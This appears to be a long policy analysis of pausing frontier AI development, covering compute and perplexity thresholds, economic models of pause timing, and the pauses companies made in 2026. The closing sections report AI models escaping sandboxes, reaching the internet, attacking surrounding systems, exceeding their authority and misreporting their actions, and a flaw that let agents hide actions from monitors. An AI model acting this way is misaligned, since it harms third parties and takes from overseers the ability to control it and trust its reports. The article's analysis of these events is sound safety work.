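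A score also doesn't show which dangers come with it. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which capabilities would appear at which level, so nobody can calculate a safe limit from his figures. thezvi also doubts that the figures prove lower perplexity caused the breakthrough in mathematics, because many other things were improving at the same time.

The scale also has an unknown floor, because some of any text is unpredictable. If a perfect predictor would still score 0.60 on OpenAI's code, going from 0.80 to 0.75 would remove a quarter of the avoidable error, while going from 0.65 to 0.60 would remove all that was left. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence near the floor, so evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger leaps.

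Comparing companies is difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Take an invented passage of 1,000 bytes. One model splits it into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80. Another splits it into 200 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 1.00. The second looks worse, but both have the same total error:

250 × 0.80 = 200 × 1.00 = 200

Dividing the total error by the number of bytes gives a fair comparison between models, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests reporting a measure of this kind. Microsoft, which uses the same tokens as OpenAI, has already made a direct comparison by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with OpenAI's permission. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol.

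Outsiders without that access can't verify OpenAI's figures, as InfoCom reports. An auditor could keep a secret set of texts and test every company's models on it. If the texts were published, a company could train on them, but one trying to stay within a limit would want its model to look worse. For example, it might leave most computer code out of pretraining and add it in a later stage, so the auditor would have to test the model again after each stage.

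For now, there is little to audit outside OpenAI and Microsoft. thezvi wants Anthropic to publish its scores too, but thinks securities law may prevent this until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends.

### Using compute to choose models for testing

Compute is a poor measure of danger but a reasonable way to decide which models need testing. In a combined design, a regulator tests every model above a compute threshold and pauses training only for those that fail. The threshold can be low, because training of a harmless model can continue after some delay for testing. The threshold would also define which models count as frontier models in Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

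A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have been manageable until recently. MIRI counted only about 30 models trained with that much compute by 2025. But the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved, which would bring in many more developers. It could also catch small firms that fine-tune someone else's large model, as Sacks fears. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a firm generally counts as a new developer only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. This exemption is sensible for paperwork but risky for a pause, because someone can remove a model's safeguards with far less compute.

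A rule based only on compute would miss a small model with dangerous abilities, so the regulator needs another way to select models for testing. The AI Act provides one by allowing the European Commission to designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold.

Perplexity could help decide when to test. Before training, a developer would declare its compute and forecast the model's perplexity. Evaluators would then examine a checkpoint each time log-perplexity fell by, say, 0.02. They would test again after reinforcement learning, when perplexity is no longer a useful guide. Using Pachocki's measure this way seems better than pausing at a fixed score, because nobody yet knows at what score training should stop.

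The combined design still depends on tests that may miss an unfamiliar danger, so a legislator could add a much higher compute ceiling at which training stops regardless of the test results. The ceiling would sometimes halt the training of a harmless model, but a company would know about the limit years in advance.

### Why a moratorium can't rely on a fixed line

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a compute threshold works fairly well for a six-month pause, because the compute needed for a given capability falls only by a factor of about 1.7. Over ten years at that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 59,000. A model trained within MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would then be as capable as one that needs 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP today, about sixty times Sacks's figure for the leading models.

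Governments could keep lowering the ceiling to compensate. After the same ten years, the ceiling would be 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second could exceed in under five hours. Progress might well slow before then, since researchers would have no large training runs to test their ideas. But Barnett warns that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

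That is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some limits on research, ideally only on work that makes AI more capable in general. Inspectors would have fairly few people to track, because few can advance the frontier. If AI models could do the research, tracking those people would achieve much less, so a moratorium that relied on it would have to begin before such models existed.

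## Does added time lower the risk, and when is it worth most?

A pause lowers the risk only if people use the time to learn how to control the next model, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research achieves. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, points out that time would still matter if AI models did most of the safety research. They might work much faster than people, but they would still have to finish the work at each stage before anyone built the next model.

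The economist Gan (2026) tries to put a value on the added time in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model's inputs are mostly guesses, but it shows which of them matter.

### Running a model and building the next one

Gan separates two dangers, using a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. State hazard comes from running a model that already exists, so it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model, and depends on how far capability rises but not on how fast.

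Suppose a hypothetical company plans to build four new models. Each month of running its latest model carries a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe, and building each new one carries a 3 percent chance. If the company builds a model every three months, the plan takes a year and the risks add up to roughly 18 percent, 6 from running models and 12 from building them. If it builds one every six months and learns nothing in the extra time, the plan takes two years and the total rises to roughly 24 percent, because the risk from running models doubles to 12. For the slower schedule to break even, safety research would have to cut that total by a quarter.

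A pause stops new steps, but the existing model keeps running unless someone switches it off. A permanent moratorium would avoid the remaining steps, so this arithmetic applies only to people who intend to build the stronger model eventually.

### What a month is worth

Gan models a single company during takeoff, the 18 months that AI Futures Project imagines between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts. The company gives 45 percent of its computing power to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, and its total computing power doubles every six months. Capability research brings stronger models sooner. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces the danger of every later model:

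monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−*S*)

If the monthly hazards sum to *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). An *H* of 1.386 gives a 75 percent chance, the figure Gan uses for takeoff at full speed.

The value of pausing for a month, measured in hazard removed, is:

*v* = *mA* − *w*

Here *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is all the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of running the current model while the company waits. At the start of takeoff, with safety research at its usual 5 percent, this gives:

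0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117

A one-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72 percent. Waiting at this point carries almost no risk because the first model is not very dangerous. Each further month lowers the chance by a little less, because less risk remains, and a twelve-month pause would bring it to 40 percent.

The 40 percent figure is an assumption taken from AI Futures Project's illustration of what regulation might achieve. Gan treated the regulation as a 12-month pause and calculated that, to produce that result, a month of safety research at the usual share would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

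The model is more informative about what a company should do during the pause. The next table applies Gan's formula to a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, after which the company resumes development at its old pace:

| Use of computing power during the pause | Value of the first month | Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause | Pausing stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to customers | 0.057 | 57 percent | Month 14.8 |
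| Safety research stays at 5 percent | 0.117 | 40 percent | Month 15.9 |
| Capability researchers' share moves to safety | 0.255 | 15 percent | Month 16.7 |

The pause is the same length in every row. The first row is the pause that AI Futures Project proposes as a stopgap. In the last row, safety researchers have eleven times their usual share of computing power but learn only about twice as fast, because Gan assumes that returns diminish and that half of what they normally learn needs no dedicated computing power. Even so, the remaining risk is about a quarter of what it is when everything goes to customers.

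Pausing stops being worthwhile near the end because the current model has become dangerous to run and there is less danger ahead for new knowledge to reduce. But this assumes that the company keeps running the dangerous model while it waits. Under Alaga and Schuett's staged pause, the developer would isolate the model that failed its test and restrict access to similar ones. That would make *w* much smaller, and if *w* were close to zero, a pause would be worth something until the end.

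### How far to trust the numbers

The 75 percent is also AI Futures Project's judgment, and many people would put it much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who gave a 25 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower figure doesn't change the advice about when to pause, because it shrinks *A* and *w* together, but it does make the pause worth less. The year-long pause that cuts a 75 percent risk to 15 percent would cut a 10 percent risk to about 1 percent, a reduction of 9 percentage points instead of 60.

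The productivity of safety research matters more. Suppose a regulator promises both to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times Gan's ceiling, which allows each of three companies about 1.6 percent a month, so research would have to halve the hazard almost six times. With every chip working on safety, this would take at least 17.2 months, and the regulator has 30 (the 18 months of takeoff plus the year of delay). If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum would rise to more than 34 months, and no rule could keep both promises.

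Gan also assumes that the company obeys whatever rule the regulator sets and that a rival never reacts, which avoids two of the hardest problems. Gan represents the rival with a one-year limit on delay, based on AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if American development halted. When Gan repeated the main calculations with a 36-month takeoff, nearly all the comparisons still favored the same option.

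### What customers lose

The safest policy Gan examines starts with a year in which the company does only safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat its original development schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. Every milestone arrives exactly a year late, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 2 percent.

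Customers would receive nothing for 30 months. Over five years, the loss would be only 13 percent of the value of the company's services, because rapid growth in computing power and quality makes the later years worth far more. A company and its customers would be unlikely to see the loss as that small.

A cheaper version spends 7.5 months on safety research, then keeps serving customers while development continues. It costs 4.1 percent of the value over five years and about half of the value over the first two, and leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. The saving depends on confidence in how productive safety research will be. A regulator who thought it might be only 70 percent as productive as assumed would need something close to the expensive version to keep both promises.

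### Six rules compared

Gan then compares six ways of slowing a company down. Apart from the minimum safety share, which delays nothing, each rule uses the full year of allowed delay. The table shows how many percentage points each takes off the 75 percent chance of catastrophe, first at the assumed productivity of safety research and then at a quarter of it:

| Rule | Assumed productivity | A quarter of it |
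|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 58.6 | 15.3 |
| Pause, with capability researchers' computing power moved to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 |
| Minimum share for safety, taken from customers | 29.1 | 7.4 |
| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | 12.3 | 6.4 |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 10.5 | Risk rises by 24.5 |
| Delay before a model may do AI research | 6.8 | Risk rises by 12.1 |

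The pauses do slightly worse here than in the earlier table because the company now restarts with all the computing power it has gained, and so has less time to learn before it finishes. The rules that move computing power into safety research early do best in both columns.

The monthly ceiling on hazard leaves about a 64 percent chance of catastrophe in Gan's simulation, although AI Futures Project thinks it might be the ideal rule. The simulated company runs at full speed until the hazard reaches the ceiling, about 13 months in, and then slows down just enough to stay below it. It spends a long time running dangerous models near the limit, and even longer if safety research is weak. The policy that begins with a year of safety research keeps to the same ceiling but leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, so how well a ceiling works depends heavily on how a company complies. AI Futures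 Project expects companies to comply by adopting safer methods and better monitoring, which the simulation leaves out.

The research delay does badly for a similar reason. It slows a company most when its models have recently improved fastest. That happens late in takeoff, when each extra month is most dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing, the delay would raise the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, and the minimum shares would raise it by 5.4.

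### Early or late?

AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time late in takeoff, when moving too quickly is more dangerous and more capable models can help with the safety work. The group criticises its own minimum shares because a fixed percentage adds most of the time while models are still fairly weak. It also sees some advantages in slowing down early, since governments that wait might change their minds, or might agree that the milestone had passed only after companies had gone well beyond it.

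In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is at the beginning, because what researchers learn then protects every later model. By the time of a late pause, the company has already taken some of the dangerous steps. Gan tests AI Futures Project's argument by assuming that the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, and the best time to start the pause is still month 0. If instead half of the early knowledge becomes useless by the end of takeoff, the best start moves only to month 2.1, with a negligible gain. With both changes, it moves to month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for pausing at month 0.

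By the formula, starting too early therefore adds 3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, whereas waiting until month 9.2 raises it from 15 to 24 percent if Gan's original assumptions turn out to be right. This is a reason to start early for someone who doesn't know how quickly safety knowledge goes out of date.

Gan's paper isn't a reason to start a pause today, however, because its month 0 is the day AI fully automates coding, which is still in the future on AI Futures Project's median forecasts. Even an "early" pause in the paper would start later than the one the 2023 letter called for. The two sides could agree to pause at that milestone and still disagree about whether to save some of the pause time for the following year.

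A limit on risk can also determine when a pause has to start. Using the assumptions that favour waiting, Gan looked for 12-month pauses that would keep the monthly hazard below 15 percent. Only pauses starting between months 13.5 and 15.8 did so. With earlier pauses, researchers learned too little to protect the final models, and later pauses began after the company had already exceeded the limit.

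### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive if they care only about living longer and better lives. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. Waiting for a better surgeon may be wise, but the patient could die first.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence arrives safely, it cures ageing and gives them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it immediately raises life expectancy when:

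(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Those figures compare building it now with never building it. If people can choose the date, waiting another year makes sense as long as it lowers the risk by more than the chance of dying that year. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent, safety research removes a quarter of the remaining risk each year, and about 2.5 percent of people die annually. The best wait in this model is a little over three years. An earlier launch is better if safety research progresses very slowly, because waiting gains little, or very quickly, because the risk soon becomes small.

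Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. He expects safety research to be moderately productive until artificial general intelligence (AGI, a term he deliberately leaves loose) exists. Once researchers have the real system to study, they might make very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, then slow down as they run out of tractable problems. On these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for some months or a few years after reaching AGI but before releasing it widely. It can even be worth hurrying to AGI to start the productive period sooner.

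Bostrom's view is close to AI Futures Project's and depends on the same assumption that stronger models make research more productive. He doesn't have measurements of that burst of progress either. If it turned out to be small, his reason for hurrying would disappear.

Bostrom's choice of whose interests to count matters just as much. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, takes humanity's survival as the goal and weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Waiting is then worthwhile until another year would lower the AI risk by less than the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity. If that chance were 0.1 percent, the best wait in the earlier example would be about 14 years instead of three. Bostrom says in a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had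 planned to analyse this perspective too, but left it out because the paper was already long.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* said it assumed away almost every moral and practical problem and had "close to zero relevance for policy", but expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom called the paper's mostly accelerationist position abhorrent, even though he is 58 and Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should generally prefer an earlier date for superintelligence. Bostrom replied on LessWrong that he sees the paper's perspective as only one component of a more complicated view.

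One of his results is useful whatever date people prefer. He supposes that nobody knows how risky the system is, and that researchers test it each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, but they still help, because a developer who follows them launches sooner when the system keeps passing and waits longer when it keeps failing. This supports ending a pause when a condition is met instead of on a set date, as long as the people in charge act on the test results.

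### Waiting to find out

A pause can be useful even if safety research achieves nothing, because people may find out in the meantime whether the danger is real. Economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology might cause a disaster, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to switch back in time. As years pass without a disaster, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe.

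For example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would cause a disaster in 30 percent of years. The chance that it is dangerous after five quiet years is:

(0.2 × 0.7⁵) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7⁵ + 0.8) ≈ 4 percent

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because adopting it too early would do more harm.

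Their model is about adopting a technology that already exists, so it fits a delay in release or internal use better than a halt to training. Five years without incident using today's models would provide little evidence about a much stronger model that nobody had built, so the learning would partly have to start over with each new generation. Another economic model, by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, allows for many ways of learning about a technology's dangers. According to Gan, they show that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee.

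### Compute overhang

The time gained by a pause may not last. If companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms while training is halted, they can train a much more powerful model as soon as it resumes. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. He worries that progress would then be explosive, and that people would have had no chance to get used to weaker AI first.

In Gan's model, a company that pauses for 12 months at the start of takeoff and then uses all its computing power finishes takeoff only 5.2 months late. Its computing power quadruples during the pause, which doubles the speed of its research when it resumes, so this overhang cancels more than half of the delay.

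Gan finds that this catching up lowers the risk. Even if safety research achieved nothing, the pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points, because the company would wait with a fairly safe model and then spend less time running each of the dangerous ones. The result depends on the assumption that building a stronger model is equally dangerous however quickly a company does it. Supporters of pacing reject that assumption. If testers have half as long to examine each model, they will probably miss more. Gan accepts that catching up could add risk if the hazard rose more than proportionally with speed.

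It also matters whether the halt is short or long. With Gan's rates of growth, the build-up looks like this:

| Length of halt | Computing power at restart | Speed of research at restart |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 2 times |
| 5 years | 1,024 times | 32 times |

Splitting a halt into shorter ones doesn't get rid of the build-up. Four three-month pauses spread evenly through takeoff would delay the end by about 7.2 months, while a single 12-month pause halfway through would delay it by about 8.1, so the company recovers several months either way. But staged pauses have an advantage over a single long halt because the speed rises by about a fifth at each restart, instead of doubling at a single restart, and evaluators can examine the models between restarts.

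The scenario in the last row of the table is unlikely, because few companies would keep doubling their computing power for five years if they couldn't train anything with it. Overhang may even build up faster per month during a short pause, because everyone expects to need the chips again soon. The danger in a moratorium is that it could collapse while large data centres still exist. AI Futures Project describes unused computing power under an international agreement as "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement broke down. *AI 2040*, its longer plan for international control, therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". MIRI's treaty would deal with part of the problem by tracking chips and restricting research on better ones.

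History gives some support to both sides. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but their designers kept working. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and within two months it had exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, more than three times as powerful as any before it. Skyscraper heights showed no comparable jump. The Empire State Building was the world's tallest building from 1931 until 1970, and although steel, cranes and engineering all improved in that time, the tower that overtook it was only about 9 percent taller.

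The difference may be that the Soviet government badly wanted a bigger bomb, while hardly anyone could make money from a much taller building. AI companies in 2026 are more like the Soviet government in this respect. Neither case is a close match, however, because AI can help design its successors, unlike bombs or buildings.

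## Will companies bear the cost of pausing?

Gan's calculations assume that a company stops when a regulator tells it to. So far, companies have decided for themselves when to pause frontier training, and one that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

### Why a company would rather continue

Suppose that two equally advanced companies, Elm and Fir, are each deciding whether to stop training for six months. If both continue, each makes $4 billion. Pausing costs a company $5 billion in lost business, of which its rival picks up $4 billion. It also makes a catastrophe less likely, which is worth $2 billion to each of them. All these numbers are invented. The table gives the results in billions of dollars, with Elm's first:

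| | Fir pauses | Fir continues |
|---|---|---|
| Elm pauses | 7, 7 | 1, 10 |
| Elm continues | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

Elm makes $3 billion more by continuing, whatever Fir does, and Fir is in the same position. So both continue and each makes $4 billion, though each would have made $7 billion if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Different terms can change the decision. This table shows how much better or worse off a company is if it pauses, whatever its rival does:

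| Terms | Effect of pausing |
|---|---|
| Six-month pause, as above | −$3 billion |
| Six-week pause, with a quarter of the cost and a quarter of the benefit | −$0.75 billion |
| Six-week pause, with a quarter of the cost and three-quarters of the benefit | +$0.25 billion |
| Six-month pause, with a $4 billion fine for continuing | +$1 billion |

A shorter pause changes the decision only if most of the benefit comes in the first weeks, as it might when engineers are closing security holes they already know about. A fine works if it exceeds the $3 billion a company gains by continuing. If regulators caught only half of violators, the fine would have to exceed $6 billion.

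A visible trigger helps because pauses may recur. If both companies can see when a pause is due and whether the other has stopped, each can promise to pause for as long as the other does. A company that cheats makes an extra $3 billion once, then loses $3 billion at every later trigger because its rival no longer cooperates. With these numbers, cheating isn't profitable if each trigger has at least a 50 percent chance of being followed by another. If a company could cheat twice before its rival noticed, the chance would have to be at least 71 percent. If either company believes that the next model will settle the race, the threat of losing future cooperation won't deter it.

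Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied a harsher version of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk), and more safety makes it slower. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If the teams know one another's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It will do so unless:

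*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

The size of the leader's lead therefore limits how careful it can be. If the lead is 0.2 and the teams consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), the leader accepts an 80 percent risk of disaster. The risk falls to 60 percent if they consider a rival's victory half as good as their own (*e* = 0.5).

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can become more reckless when they know more about one another's capabilities. This is compatible with the case for a visible trigger, but it suggests that companies should be careful about what they share. Proof that a rival has stopped training makes it easier for a company to stop too, while news that the rival is only slightly behind may make it harder.

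These calculations leave out the damage a company could suffer from its own model. If Elm thinks its unfinished model could break out and attack another business, it might expect the lawsuits and lost customers to cost it far more than $5 billion. Elm would then stop even if Fir carried on.

### What a pause costs

Work on customer-facing products continued during OpenAI's August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Most of the cost of a training halt comes later, when the next model is late.

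A hypothetical company earns $4 billion a month and expects its next model to add $1 billion a month. Delaying that model by six weeks would cost the company about $1.5 billion. If a rival released a better model in the meantime and took a tenth of the company's customers for a year, the company would lose another $4.8 billion. A joint pause would avoid much of the second loss, which is why companies care so much about what their rivals do.

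Delaying a model also slows research, because the company has to wait longer to use it in building the next one. In his November essay, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Anthropic had delayed a release before. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

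Some costs continue after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the models it monitors. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that meeting the company's new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Being careful can also help a company, especially in hiring. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them in order to fit in at Anthropic. Even if Amodei is right, a rival would lose much less by copying a testing policy than by giving up several months of progress.

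### What companies promised

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards required at each. It committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. This self-imposed staged pause applied regardless of what competitors did, although the policy allowed for loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state.

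Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, made a similar promise at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below them. But each company chose its own thresholds, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise.

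The companies weakened their promises as keeping them came closer to requiring a sacrifice. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models of that class so that it no longer covered theft by certain insiders.

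In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. It argued, in an explanation quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that "if one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" while others continued without strong protections, the world could become less safe. Anthropic said the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

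This reasonably describes what happens to Elm if it pauses and Fir doesn't. But some competitor will nearly always continue, so a company can use this argument to justify never pausing. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading company has the least to lose by waiting, but if the top companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic may seldom think its lead is big enough.

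Anthropic's later offers also depended on other companies. Its June pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches. In September, Amodei called for slower development across the industry, but Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that Anthropic's only unilateral promise was to admit outside evaluators. Other executives who agreed with him gave up even less. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

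Infobae's criticism was fair when it appeared, but about six weeks later Anthropic told prospective investors that it had chosen to delay a pretraining run, though no rival had agreed to do the same. Anthropic's unconditional pledge was a poor guide to what the company would do, since it announced no training pause while the pledge was in force but delayed a run within months of dropping it.

### The pauses of 2026

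OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed different kinds of work during the year:

| Company and date | What stopped | Length | Stated reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after July's attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | To secure its research systems | Other research and customer products |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To set and meet higher safety standards | Smaller runs and evaluations |
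| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the environments | To improve alignment and security | Sales of Claude |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI, 28 September | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its actions | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
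| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To protect model weights and improve alignment | Smaller research projects and sales of Claude |

OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face attack was broader than the two-week halt. The company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that let them run code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored the ability to run code in a safer form, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume.

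On 7 August OpenAI found that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted it further. Many Astra jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. This was close to a staged pause, because a test result had triggered safeguards that OpenAI's written policy required. But OpenAI itself wrote the policy, ran the tests and judged the safeguards. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold, and said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the protections were good enough for release. It began releasing the model two days later.

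OpenAI had some evidence for that decision. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July attack to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. However, the UK's AI Security Institute later found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

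Anthropic took a different view of its own models that summer, saying in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios observed in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both prepared to go public. Two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed the pause in its higher-risk training environments. Anthropic's two statements are compatible because a company can stop using some training tasks while still developing the model.

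OpenAI's September halt came 23 days after it restarted its largest run. An agent in training reached a public chatbot through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The company then halted its most capable models far more widely than it had in July.

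During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no escape route that agents could easily use without its monitors noticing. Eleven days was long enough to find and fix serious weaknesses, but OpenAI couldn't tell from the exercise how many remained.

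OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, so any rival that had stopped to match it could have gone on waiting for three weeks after OpenAI resumed. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, had reported other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two nonprofits it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

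The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was separate, because the model that escaped in September was a different one. OpenAI lost a product it had expected to build into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves "a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A model that keeps working through difficulties is more useful to customers but may also be more likely to ignore limits. This suggests that meeting a safety standard could make a product worse as well as delay it.

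Anthropic's November delay is unusual because no incident caused it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company also delayed wide internal use of an advanced model to allow more testing. Reassigning senior engineers is expensive, so the delay involved more than a change of date. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

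Companies have paused, but only briefly or in part, and in every case the company decided when it had done enough. OpenAI's broadest halt lasted 11 days, and the longer delays left other research and sales running. Amodei himself has written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

These pauses were also much easier to bear than the pauses many safety proposals require. The security work had clear tasks, and much of its benefit came quickly, as in Elm's shorter pause. A year spent trying to understand whether a model was deceiving its developers might leave a company with no results to show, while a competitor took its customers. We can't tell from either company's conduct in 2026 whether it would accept that.

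### Investors and rivals

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning its delay made headlines. At the $2 trillion valuation the company was reportedly seeking in September, that would be about $140 billion, which seems far too much to attribute to a six-week delay. Tech Trenches gives another possible cause. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares.

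Investors also had some earlier notice of the delay. In its share prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic said it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Both disclosures came before the company's flotation on 19 November, which raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

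The flotation is better evidence than one morning's trading that investors will tolerate a short delay. But nobody knows what they would have paid for the shares without the delay, and Anthropic was still launching products. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before trading began.

Google gave Anthropic a reason to worry about falling behind. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last of them, Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. In September, Google had disclosed a safety incident of its own, in which Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May.

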